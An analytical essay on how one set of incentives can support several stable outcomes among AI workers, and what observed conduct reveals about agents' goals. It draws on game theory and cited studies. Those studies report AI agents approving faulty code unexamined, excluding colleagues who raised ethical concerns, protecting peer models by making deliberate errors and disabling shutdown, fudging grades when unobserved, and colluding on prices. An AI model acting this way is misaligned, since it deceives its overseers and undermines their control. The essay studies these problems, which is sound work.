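# Multiple equilibria among AI workers and what they show about the agents' goals

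## Two explanations for the same conduct in a workforce of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. An AI worker is an agent that holds a job in an organization, which scores or rewards its results. Organizations increasingly use many agents together, and what serves one AI worker best usually depends on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematics of such dependence, shows that the same set of rewards can then support several stable patterns of conduct, some good for the organization and some bad. Bad conduct is therefore hard to interpret, because it may result from the rewards alone or from goals the agents have that nobody assigned to them.

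Consider a software team in which AI workers write code and approve one another's changes. In the first weeks each reviewer goes through a colleague's change closely and sends some of them back. Later the approvals come within seconds, and faulty code reaches customers. The arrangement itself is ordinary by now. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% answered that their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

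The manager of this team could explain the change in two ways. Perhaps the scoring rewards finished tickets and gives nothing for catching a fault in another agent's work, so each agent scores best by skipping the check. Or perhaps the agents are pursuing something nobody asked of them, such as saving effort or protecting another agent from a bad mark. If the scoring is the problem, the manager would need to change it, because a new model under the old scoring may well end up skipping checks too. If the problem is goals that came out of training, the manager would need to retrain or replace the agents, because an agent with such a goal might respond to a new bonus for thoroughness with reviews that only look thorough.

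Both explanations assume that the agents could check properly if they had reason to. A manager should test this assumption first. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes teams whose agents occasionally re-ran a colleague's computations but never verified a colleague's claims about the state of the environment. In a related failure, lead agents file their work before colleagues have replied, which the paper attributes to poor handling of long exchanges. Neither a bonus nor suspicion about motives would fix that lack of skill.

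### Payoffs, goals and equilibria

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides a small game in which the incentive explanation can be stated exactly. In this checking game, each of two agents either gives up points to check for a hazard in the other's task ("check") or gets on with its own work ("local"). An agent's payoff is the score the organization assigns it for a given combination of all the agents' actions. When both agents check, for instance, each earns 0.55. An incentive-only model assumes that each agent pursues only its assigned payoff, so it predicts that an agent will check only when doing so is worth it in points. An own goal is something an agent pursues that its assigned payoff does not reward, such as saving effort by skipping a check that would have raised its payoff.

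A best response is the action that earns an agent the most, given what it expects the others to do. In the checking game, the team reward arrives only if both agents check, so an agent's best response to a partner it expects to work locally is to work locally too. A dominant action is best whatever the others do, and local work becomes dominant once a check costs more than 0.15. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Both agents working locally is a Nash equilibrium because neither would gain by becoming the only one that checks.

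Writers on AI safety often use "misalignment" for both of the things this vocabulary separates. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, whereas Joe Carlsmith applies it to "unintended behavior that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". If a team skips checks because its scoring rewards haste, nobody intended that behavior, and Carlsmith's definition could count the badly chosen score as a problem with the team's objectives. A manager told only that the team is misaligned therefore would not know what to repair.

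### The incentive-only model as a baseline

An incentive-only model is a useful baseline for AI agents, though few people believe it describes them fully. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that standard economic models are a natural first description because developers build AI systems by optimization, which is also how economists model people. But a designer cannot write a reward that covers every contingency, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The model shows what conduct to expect if only the assigned payoff mattered to the agents, and any departure from that conduct needs explaining.

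In one of Malenfant's experiments, the incentive-only baseline predicted behavior well. A script fixed the partner's behavior so that the team succeeded if the tested agent checked and failed if it did not. Malenfant varied the cost of checking and the tested agent's share of the team reward. An agent that checked bore that cost and gave up the 0.35 it could have earned on its own work. Since the whole team reward was worth 1, the baseline prediction is that the agent should check when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the cost, or 0.45 when the cost is 0.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from its own work to checking at shares that were, on average, 0.013 from the predicted ones.

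Two Anthropic models departed from the baseline. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, although both had answered every test question about the payoffs correctly. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Malenfant considers the records consistent with policies that prioritize safety, which would make this a goal of the models' own, and a benign one. Fable 5 checked at nearly the same rate regardless of how much payoff it gave up, so a fixed habit of checking would also fit its record. Either way, arithmetic mistakes are an unlikely explanation, and the assigned payoff cannot account for the conduct.

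The comparison was possible because the script left the partner no choice. When the partner can choose, at a cost of 0.10, the checking game has two equilibria, one in which both agents check and one in which both work locally. A model based only on incentives is consistent with either. It still rules out some conduct, such as a settled pattern in which one agent always checks and the other never does, but not the conduct that worried the manager. A manager who had expected the good equilibrium might see the bad one and wrongly infer a bad motive. The manager could as easily make the opposite mistake, because agents with their own goal of avoiding effort would look just like agents stuck in the bad equilibrium.

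Counting more cases of the same conduct does little to show which explanation is correct. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) raises this difficulty about safety tests of single models, which commonly report a figure such as the blackmail rate, the proportion of runs in which a model resorts to blackmail. Such a figure measures how often the behavior occurs but does not identify its cause.

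### Groups against single agents

A manager might try to get around the problem by testing one agent alone, reasoning that if it behaves well, its goals are sound and a team of its copies will behave well too. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly studied its Claude models.

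The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which business success conflicts with ethics. Ten concern a consultancy, where agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern email one another and produce a proposal for a client. Each of the ten is based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. The other two concern a software team, where a project-manager agent divides the work among coding agents, who need a colleague's approval for their code. One software task is a news recommender, with data in which misinformation attracts more views. The other is a treatment policy for patients who may have sepsis, in which treating someone costs eight times as much as discharging them. A single agent running the same model also did the same tasks. Every result received a business score and an ethics score, each from 0 to 1. In the consultancy, a language model judged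 ethics against Anthropic's published constitution, which Claude is trained to follow. In the software tasks, the ethics score was based on the share of misinformation recommended or of sepsis cases missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, groups of agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. The differences were widest in the consultancy. One scenario involved a bank that wants more profit from consumer loans. According to Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the group scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed financial-health programs instead. The group proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

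Refusals of this kind earn a perfect ethics score, and they account for about 22% of the gap. On the original seven-point scale, single agents led groups by 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals blind also rated the groups lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents, although their ratings agreed only moderately with the language model's (a rank correlation of 0.57).

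The transcripts contain something close to the manager's case. Reviewers in the software team tended to run the existing tests and approve tickets without looking for conflicts with their own work. In one run of the news task, a coding agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the ranking agent to approve it. The ranking agent had developed a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency. In the consultancy, agents with narrow assignments ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns and left those colleagues off later emails.

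So one agent's conduct does not show how a group will behave, even when every member is the same model. Nor does a group's predatory loan plan show that any of its agents would have written one alone. The study cannot establish whether incentives or the agents' own goals explain this conduct. Shen and colleagues gave the agents roles and a common aim but no individual payoffs, so nobody can work out whether a careless approval was a best response.

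The comparison of models is still suggestive. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 reduced the ethics penalty for working as a group from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but the penalty stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Organizational structure mattered far less across 90 sampled consultancies that differed in size, hierarchy and lines of contact. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, had a penalty similar to Opus 4.1's. Two OpenAI models had no consistent penalty, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the required format.

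Changing the model while keeping the tasks fixed removed most of the problem in two of the three settings. This is evidence that replacing the model can sometimes fix the problem. It is weaker evidence that the agents' own goals caused it, because a new model might just be better at keeping an ethical constraint in mind while working on a narrow subtask, or might expect more diligence from its colleagues and so settle into a better equilibrium.

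### Assigned objectives or goals from training

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) states the incentive explanation in a strong form. It discusses AI sellers that keep competition soft without being told to, and attributes the problem to objectives that leave out the welfare of the wider system: "Each agent faithfully pursues its assigned goal", and the harm comes from the interaction. The same account fits the software team. If the score counts closed tickets and careful reviews delay them, agents that competently pursue the score will stop doing the reviews. On this account, tests of single agents would miss the problem because no agent is faulty on its own. The paper proposes changing the payoffs until compliance is each agent's best response. It would do this with a "governance graph", a formal set of rules that fixes who may act, what others can observe and which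 actions reduce an agent's payoff, backed by monitoring and sanctions.

The weak point is the word "faithfully". A sanction works on an agent that pursues its payoff, but Pierucci and colleagues argue elsewhere in the same paper that capable models form internal goals that their developers did not intend and that fine-tuning can leave intact. They attribute groups' drift toward collusion partly to such goals. Both explanations can therefore be true, because a team may have both poor scoring and agents that would not respond fully to better scoring.

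Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, focus on the agents' own goals. In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent whose actions or knowledge the principal cannot fully observe. A supervising AI is in the same position with the agents below it, because each works from its own context and reasoning, and inspecting all of it would defeat the purpose of delegating. Hidden information does no harm while everyone's goals agree, but Rauba and colleagues argue that goals will often differ, since training can give models goals that nobody specified, such as self-preservation. The result is what economists call agency loss, a gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one it gets.

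Experiments give this some support. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model although no user had given them that goal. Their methods included making deliberate errors and disabling shutdown processes. This behavior can look much like a failed review. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a critic agent, assigned to grade its peers, that appeared to grade accurately when it thought humans were watching and took steps to fudge the scores when it thought they were not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told the magazine that the prompt had not mentioned peer preservation. *The Shadow Self* (2026) lists a less dramatic possible motive for misaligned behavior, effort minimization, which it describes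 as the use of loopholes and shortcuts that defeat the purpose of an instruction.

These findings are a reason to consider whether agents in any team of reviewers have goals of their own, but they do not show that agents in a particular team are acting on such goals. The critic agent learned about its relationship with the peer from documents that the experimenters had placed in its environment, and most code reviews contain no such documents. Some results fit either explanation. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), researchers ran 22,500 interactions in which three recent models had to choose between working out an answer independently, which took some effort, and going along with others. The models shifted from independent judgment to conformity at about two on a measure of interaction depth that the researchers devised. An agent might conform because it expects others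 to have done the work, which could be a sensible response to its incentives, or because training gave it a preference for agreement.

The remedies also divide less neatly between the two explanations than the manager first thought. Rauba and colleagues believe that AI agents have goals of their own, yet they still recommend better incentives. Their example is a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus, payable only on a good find, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. But the owner can set that bonus only by knowing how much the miner minds the extra effort, and the employer of an AI worker with an unknown goal of its own has no equivalent knowledge. Hadfield and Koh say AI workers' reward functions could be designed so that the workers have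 no reason to shirk, which no employer can do with people. They add that advanced systems may be harder to control because they are opaque. Rauba and colleagues doubt that training rewards will be enough, because such rewards have not so far stopped goals like self-preservation from emerging.

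## How one set of incentives supports several stable outcomes

Malenfant's checking game is small enough to solve by hand. Checking has a cost of 0.10, and an agent that checks also gives up the 0.35 it would earn from local work, but it can then warn its partner of a hazard. An agent receives 0.15 for completing its own task safely, which is possible only if its partner checked. If both agents do so, each also receives 0.50, half of the team reward. The table gives the total payoffs. Its last column shows them for a checking cost of 0.20, which matter once the game repeats.

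| Agent's action | Partner's action | Agent's payoff, cost 0.10 | Agent's payoff, cost 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Check | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Check | Local | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Local | Check | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Local | Local | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Malenfant derives the payoffs under the simplifying assumptions that the agents choose at the same time, warnings are truthful, partners act on them, and nobody can guess a hazard without checking.

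Suppose both agents check, each at a cost of 0.10. An agent that switches to local work earns 0.35 and saves 0.10 but loses the 0.50 team reward. Its payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.50, so it has no reason to switch. Now suppose both work locally. An agent that starts checking gives up 0.35 and incurs the 0.10 cost without earning any reward, so its payoff falls from 0.35 to −0.10. Both combinations are therefore Nash equilibria.

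When one agent checks and its partner works locally, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because an equilibrium requires that neither agent can gain by switching alone. The checker can raise its payoff from −0.10 to 0.35 by working locally instead, and its partner can raise its payoff from 0.50 to 0.55 by checking too.

The 0.15 for a safe task doesn't affect these decisions, because an agent's safety depends on what its partner does, but it does make the good equilibrium more valuable. Each agent is 0.20 better off when both check than when both work locally, yet an agent that already expects its partner to check gains only 0.05 by checking too. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

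In another equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, checking with probability 0.90. Checking and local work then both earn an agent 0.485 on average, so neither agent can do better by changing its odds. This equilibrium is fragile because an agent should always check if it thinks its partner is slightly more likely than that to check, and never check if it thinks its partner is slightly less likely to. Since checking is better only when the partner is more than 90% likely to check, local work is the safer choice for an agent unsure of its partner. This property is called risk dominance, and some theories use it to predict which equilibrium agents will play.

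### More agents and other costs

The game extends to any number of agents arranged in a ring, where each can check the next one's task and the team reward arrives only if everyone checks. Write n for the number of agents, k for the cost of a check and αᵢ for agent i's share of the team reward, whose total value is 0.50 × n. Malenfant proves that everyone working locally is always an equilibrium, and that everyone checking is an equilibrium exactly when, for every agent i,

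n × αᵢ × 0.50 ≥ 0.35 + k.

The left side is what an agent loses by spoiling the team's success, and the right side is what it gains by going back to its own work. No mixture of checkers and non-checkers can be an equilibrium, because the team reward is already lost and any agent still checking would gain 0.35 + k by stopping.

With equal shares, the number of agents cancels out and the condition becomes k ≤ 0.15, so a team of ten can sustain checking at the same costs as a pair. But it is harder for each of the ten to be confident that all the others will check. At a cost of 0.10, an agent should check only if the chance that all its colleagues check is at least 90%. If each of nine colleagues independently checks 95% of the time, that chance is about 63%. To bring it up to 90%, each would have to check almost 99% of the time.

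Unequal shares can remove the good equilibrium. Suppose two agents split the reward 60 to 40. The agent with the smaller share would get 0.40 from the team's success but give up 0.45 to secure it, so it works locally, and its partner's check is wasted. Its partner's larger share doesn't help, because the condition has to hold for the agent with the least to gain.

For two agents with equal shares, the cost of checking alone determines how many stable outcomes there are. Below 0.15, the agents can settle into either both checking or both working locally. At exactly 0.15, if one agent checks, the other earns the same whether it checks or works locally. Above 0.15, the only equilibrium is for both to work locally. Between 0.15 and 0.30, this is worse for the agents as well as their employer, since both agents would earn more if both checked. Above 0.30, the agents themselves do better when neither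 checks.

Making checks free would not remove the bad equilibrium, in which both agents do local work, because an agent that checked alone would still give up 0.35 of local work and get nothing in return. To remove that equilibrium, a contract would have to make checking worthwhile for an agent whose partner does not check.

### Jobs that require different roles

In the checking game, agents in equilibrium do the same thing, but other jobs reward a division of labor. Suppose that a single check uncovers both hazards, so that each agent receives 0.50 whenever at least one of them checks, leaving out the 0.15 for simplicity. An agent whose partner works locally earns 0.40 by checking and 0.35 by working locally, so it should check. An agent whose partner checks earns 0.40 by also checking and 0.85 by working locally, so it should work locally.

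This game also has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, but in each, one agent checks and the other free-rides. The agents disagree about which is better because each wants to be the one earning 0.85. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists multiple equilibria of this kind among the causes of conflict between AI systems, because a resource can be split in several reasonable ways and the parties may make incompatible demands.

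Copies of one model with identical instructions have no basis for deciding which of them should check. If they behave identically, their only equilibrium is for each to check at random with probability 0.10, so nobody checks in 81% of rounds. Assigning one of them the role of reviewer would fix this, but it would not help in the original game, where a lone reviewer is worse off than if it had not reviewed.

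A manager therefore has to know which game the agents are playing before drawing conclusions from a record in which one agent does all the checking. Incentives alone would produce that record when one check is enough, but they would not in the original game.

### Repeating the game

AI workers on a team usually meet more than once, and repetition can create a good equilibrium where a single round has none. At a cost of 0.20, the single round is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players end up worse off by taking their dominant actions. An agent earns more by working locally whether its partner checks (0.50 against 0.45) or not (0.35 against −0.20). Both therefore work locally and earn 0.35 each, although each would earn 0.45 if both checked.

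Now let the same two agents play round after round, each seeing what the other did. Suppose each follows a simple rule: check as long as both have always checked, and after any lapse work locally forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. An agent that keeps to the rule earns 0.45 in every round, worth

0.45 + 0.45δ + 0.45δ² + … = 0.45 / (1 − δ).

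An agent that skips a check earns 0.50 now and 0.35 in every later round, worth

0.50 + 0.35δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

δ ≥ (0.50 − 0.45) / (0.50 − 0.35) = 1/3.

The numerator is the gain from skipping one check, and the denominator is how much the cheating agent's payoff falls afterward. With a discount factor of 0.5, keeping to the rule is worth 0.90 and skipping is worth 0.85. At 0.2, skipping is worth more, at about 0.59 compared with about 0.56 for keeping to the rule.

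The discount factor can represent an agent's patience or the chance that the game continues. An organization that often reshuffles its teams reduces that chance and so lowers the discount factor. In this game, two agents that care equally about every round could sustain checking if, after each round, they had at least a one-in-three chance of working together again. They would also need a record of earlier rounds, because an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one cannot carry out the threat.

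The threat is believable because carrying it out is an equilibrium. Once both agents expect local work forever, neither can gain by checking. For the same reason, although repetition adds a better outcome, mutual local work from the first round remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are.

An agent can always guarantee itself 0.35 by working locally, so no harsher threat is available. Local work in every round is therefore the only possible outcome when the discount factor is below one third. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of sudden change at one half. The players always defect below that value, and many new equilibria appear at once when the discount factor reaches it. A small change in how often an organization reassigns its agents could therefore determine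 whether its incentives support one outcome or many.

Punishment can also be temporary. If the agents respond to a skipped check with one round of local work and then resume checking, the agent that skipped gains 0.05 and loses 0.10 a round later. This loss is enough to deter skipping if the discount factor is at least one half. A stretch of missed reviews that ends by itself therefore does not prove that the arrangement has failed.

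### The folk theorem

Always checking and never checking are only two of the possible stable outcomes. Patient agents could also check every other round, for an average of 0.40 each, and treat any deviation as a breach. They could also sustain an unfair arrangement in which one agent skips every tenth check while its partner checks every round. The first agent would average about 0.455 and the second about 0.385. The second would still do better than the 0.35 it would get if cooperation collapsed, and it would accept the arrangement at a discount factor of 0.92 or more.

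The general result is the folk theorem. It uses each agent's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other agents can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the checking game this is 0.35 at either cost. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that if the agents are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that some pattern of play could reach and that give each agent more than its minimax payoff. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that the agents would want to carry out their threats if another agent deviated. The proof assumes that the game has no fixed end and that all agents can see what the others have done.

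James Friedman's older version is easier to use but covers fewer outcomes. It applies to payoffs that are better for everyone than some equilibrium of the single round, and the threat is a permanent return to that equilibrium, as in the rule for the checking game. Fudenberg and Maskin's version covers outcomes that this threat cannot support, because agents may be able to punish a cheat more severely. But severe punishment can hurt the punisher more than the cheat. For two agents, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both punish each other for a limited time and restarting that period if either fails to punish.

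With three or more agents, the theorem needs a further condition, which Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. Roughly, the agents' payoffs must be able to vary independently, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the agent they punished. In their counterexample, three players always receive exactly the same payoff. Any two of them could in principle hold the third to zero, but no equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below one quarter, because a player will not carry out a punishment that hurts itself just as much.

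This exception matters for AI workers because organizations may well reward a whole team by one common score. Such a score can rule out some of the worst outcomes and still leave more than one stable outcome. If the two agents in the checking game each received the average of their two payoffs, a lone check, with 0.10 deducted for checking, would give both of them 0.20. That is less than either 0.55 or 0.35, so both checking and both working locally would still be equilibria.

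Benoît and Krishna (1998) write in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that the theorems typically show that the set of equilibrium outcomes is "essentially unrestricted". This is slightly too strong for the checking game. Incentives alone cannot explain an agent that checks forever for a partner that never does, because the agent would earn less than the 0.35 it could get by itself. They also cannot explain an agent that never misses a check while its partner skips more than about 15% of its own. Within those limits, nearly any record of checking and skipping fits some equilibrium.

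### Games with a known end

Many jobs have a last round that is known in advance, such as the final ticket of a project. At a cost of 0.20, a known last round eliminates the good equilibrium. Nobody can punish a skipped check after the last round, so both agents work locally in that round. Because they will do so whatever happened earlier, a skipped check in the second-to-last round also goes unpunished, and both agents work locally there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the only equilibrium is local work throughout.

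At a cost of 0.10, the argument fails at its first step because the last round now has two equilibria, and the agents can choose between them based on earlier conduct. Benoit and Krishna (1985) showed in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a fixed end has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any the folk theorem allows.

Suppose agents A and B interact for four rounds and count all rounds equally. The plan is for A to check alone in the first round while B works locally, and for both to check in the other three. If either departs from the plan in the first round, both work locally for the remaining rounds. By following the plan, A earns −0.10 once and 0.55 three times, for a total of 1.55, whereas it would earn 1.40 by working locally throughout. B could gain 0.05 by also checking in the first round, but it would then lose 0.20 in each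 of the other three. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, even though A checking alone is not an equilibrium in a single round and B would be punished for helping in the first round.

Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper restates the main condition, that each player must have two different equilibrium payoffs in the single round. The checking game meets this condition at a cost of 0.10, where the payoffs are 0.55 and 0.35, and fails it at 0.20. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found a weaker requirement. Only one player needs two equilibrium payoffs if the group can use the resulting threat to make that player act in ways that give a second player two different payoffs, and so on until the group can threaten every player.

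Whether a game has several equilibria depends on more than its length. Benoît and Krishna construct an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because the discount factor declines over time towards one half and the temptation to defect is large. With a slightly smaller temptation, the same game supports every outcome the folk theorem allows. They argue that the set of equilibria depends on whether the threat of punishment later in the game is strong enough to deter deviations earlier.

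Doubt about a partner's character can provide that threat even when the payoffs do not. Fudenberg and Maskin consider a long game with a fixed end in which each player has a small chance of being what they call "crazy". A crazy player cooperates until someone fails to, then plays the single-round equilibrium from then on, even if another action would give it a higher payoff. An ordinary player therefore has a reason to cooperate early on, in case its partner is crazy.

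Their argument applies to the checking game at a cost of 0.20. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of being committed to checking in this way. With 65 rounds left, an ordinary agent that skips a check can earn at most 0.50 + 64 × 0.35, or 22.90. If it keeps checking until its partner lapses, it earns 65 × 0.45, or 29.25, if the partner is committed, and at worst −0.20 + 64 × 0.35, or 22.20, if the partner is not. Its expected total is therefore at least 22.905, slightly more than it could earn by skipping. So there is an equilibrium in which both agents check at least until 64 rounds remain, even if neither is committed.

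This makes incentives and goals harder to separate. An agent may check only because it suspects that its partner has checking as a goal of its own, and that suspicion can support good conduct even in a team where no agent has that goal. The suspicion is reasonable with AI agents, since Claude Fable 5 kept checking to its own disadvantage when Malenfant tested it.

Fudenberg and Maskin hoped this approach might help to choose between equilibria, because different outcomes seemed to need different kinds of irrationality, some more plausible than others. Benoît and Krishna prove that a single kind, a player indifferent between all outcomes, can support every payoff combination the theorem covers. On their account, judging which kinds of irrationality are plausible does not narrow the set of possible outcomes.

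### When agents cannot see one another's actions

So far each agent has known whether its partner checked. Code reviewers may know only whether faults reached customers, and a fault can get through despite an honest review. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that hold back output to keep prices up. In their model, a firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce. The price drops if a rival secretly produces more, but also if demand happens to be weak.

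The cartel can still deter cheating. The firms hold back output while the price stays above some threshold, and when it falls below, they compete for several periods before returning to the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The firms start these price wars anyway, because if they excused low prices, each of them could cheat and blame weak demand.

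The checking game behaves in the same way. Suppose the cost is 0.20, the discount factor is 0.90, the average payoffs are those in the table, and the agents see only whether a fault reached customers. This happens in 10% of rounds when both check and in 60% when one skips. One round of local work after each such fault is not enough to deter skipping, but two rounds are. Under the two-round rule, the agents check until a fault reaches customers, stop for two rounds and start again. They spend about a sixth of their time not checking, even though neither ever breaks the rule.

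The lapses make checking worthwhile the rest of the time, but someone who saw only the lapses might mistake them for laziness or for an end to cooperation. Likewise, a regulator cannot infer from a price war that a cartel has broken up.

Poor information also limits what agents can achieve, however much they care about the future. With joint punishments of this kind, the agents in the example can never average more than 0.44, because they must sometimes be punished for bad luck. Fudenberg and Maskin cite earlier work in which hidden actions keep even very patient players from some outcomes that perfectly patient players could reach.

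### Cooperation and collusion

The payoffs at a cost of 0.20 also describe two sellers if "check" is relabeled "keep the price high" and "local" is relabeled "undercut". Each seller gains by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does. The threat of a permanent price war sustains high prices if the discount factor is at least one third. The sellers' situation matches the two checkers' except in its effect on customers, whose payoffs are not in the table. Careful checking benefits customers, while high prices harm them.

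One set of incentives can also support several stable outcomes inside an organization. Suppose two AI reviewers score well when their own code passes, and each can help the other by approving its faulty work. Mutual leniency could then have the same payoffs for them as mutual checking, but it would harm the employer. A manager who keeps two agents together for a long time, so that each has a reason to check the other's work, also creates the conditions in which they could trade lenient reviews.

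Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Economists commonly distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes the tacit kind as the ability of a few large sellers to coordinate without an explicit agreement, raising prices or profits at consumers' expense. The term applies equally well to reviewers who learn, without discussing it, that they get lenient reviews when they give them.

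In *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, an article for the Dutch competition authority, de Bijl writes that firms can collude tacitly without intending to coordinate, by watching and responding to each other. De Bijl adds that this harms buyers much as a cartel would, but does not violate EU or Dutch competition rules, because a violation requires evidence of an agreement or communication. Hammond and colleagues suspect that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI agents, because their communication can take forms very unlike our own.

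Hammond and colleagues describe a case that shows what tacit collusion by software may look like. German gasoline stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. However, a rise in margins does not identify the mechanism, and these were pricing programs, not general-purpose agents that anyone could ask about their goals.

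Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues define collusion formally in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* by comparing two ways a group might behave. A change from one to the other is weakly collusive if it makes every colluder better off and every victim worse off. It is strongly collusive if both ways of behaving are also Nash equilibria. Strong collusion is therefore a harmful move between two outcomes that the same incentives support. Two patient sellers meet this definition when they go from constant undercutting to high prices backed by the threat of a price war, provided their customers count as players.

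Mutual neglect in the checking game is not strong collusion, because it hurts the agents as well as the employer. When two agents slip from checking to local work at a checking cost of 0.10, their payoffs fall from 0.55 to 0.35. They have failed to coordinate on an outcome that is better for everyone. A higher cost would not turn this slip into strong collusion either. The agents would prefer mutual neglect only at a cost above 0.30, but always checking would then earn them less than 0.35, so it could not be an equilibrium even with repetition. If this game describes the manager's software team, the agents are failing to coordinate rather than conspiring. That would not be true of reviewers who profit from each other's leniency, though their approvals might look just the same.

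Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that the definition requires a payoff for every agent, while language models may have no coherent preferences for such a payoff to represent. Agents can also change roles, so a victim in one round can be a colluder in the next. Rose and colleagues prefer to ask whether agents communicated and then took actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. They count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so their definition still covers much tacit collusion.

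The objection about preferences has a partial answer for AI workers. The organization's scoring defines payoffs whether or not the agents care about them, so one can check whether two patterns of conduct are both equilibria under that scoring. This check describes the incentives but leaves open what the agents want. Rose and colleagues' definition does not refer to payoffs, which makes it more practical for a monitor, but it cannot distinguish collusion that the scoring supports from collusion that the agents pursue even though it lowers their scores.

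Researchers also disagree about whether collusion needs threats. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps agents' payoffs above those of the single-round equilibrium while a third party's welfare falls below its level in that equilibrium. The paper cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs kept prices up and retaliated when one of them cut its price. The programs used Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error which actions bring higher rewards. By contrast, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found no evidence of credible threats among the pairs of pretrained pricing policies it studied, and suggests that realistic collusion may not rely on such threats.

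In a prisoner's dilemma, high prices are an equilibrium only if undercutting has consequences. If a seller could undercut its rival without consequences but keeps its price high, its payoff does not explain its restraint. It may not have learned what undercutting would earn, or it may be following a habit or a goal of its own.

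## What an observed equilibrium can show about agents' goals

Suppose the manager finds that two AI workers have stopped checking each other's work. This is evidence that the agents have a goal of their own only to the extent that agents with such a goal are more likely to stop checking than agents without one. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If agents with the goal would stop checking in 90% of cases and agents without it in 30%, the ratio is 3, and the observation triples the odds that these agents have the goal.

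The 30% can't be derived from the checking game alone, because at a cost of 0.10 the agents' incentives support two stable outcomes and don't determine how likely each one is. That requires a selection rule, which gives the probability that agents play each equilibrium when there are several. Econometricians had the same problem when they tried to infer firms' costs and profits from the firms' decisions, and their methods also apply to AI workers.

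### Models that leave the probabilities open

Jovanovic (1989), in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, analyzes a game much like the checking game, and Cooper (2002), in *Estimation and Identification of Structural Parameters in the Presence of Multiple Equilibria*, gives a simple version. Two agents each decide whether to take part in an activity. An agent that stays out gets nothing. An agent that takes part bears a cost, and earns λ only if the other takes part too. The cost changes from round to round and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both staying out is always an equilibrium, and both taking part is also one whenever the cost is no higher than λ. An outsider who sees the agents' choices but not the costs wants to estimate λ.

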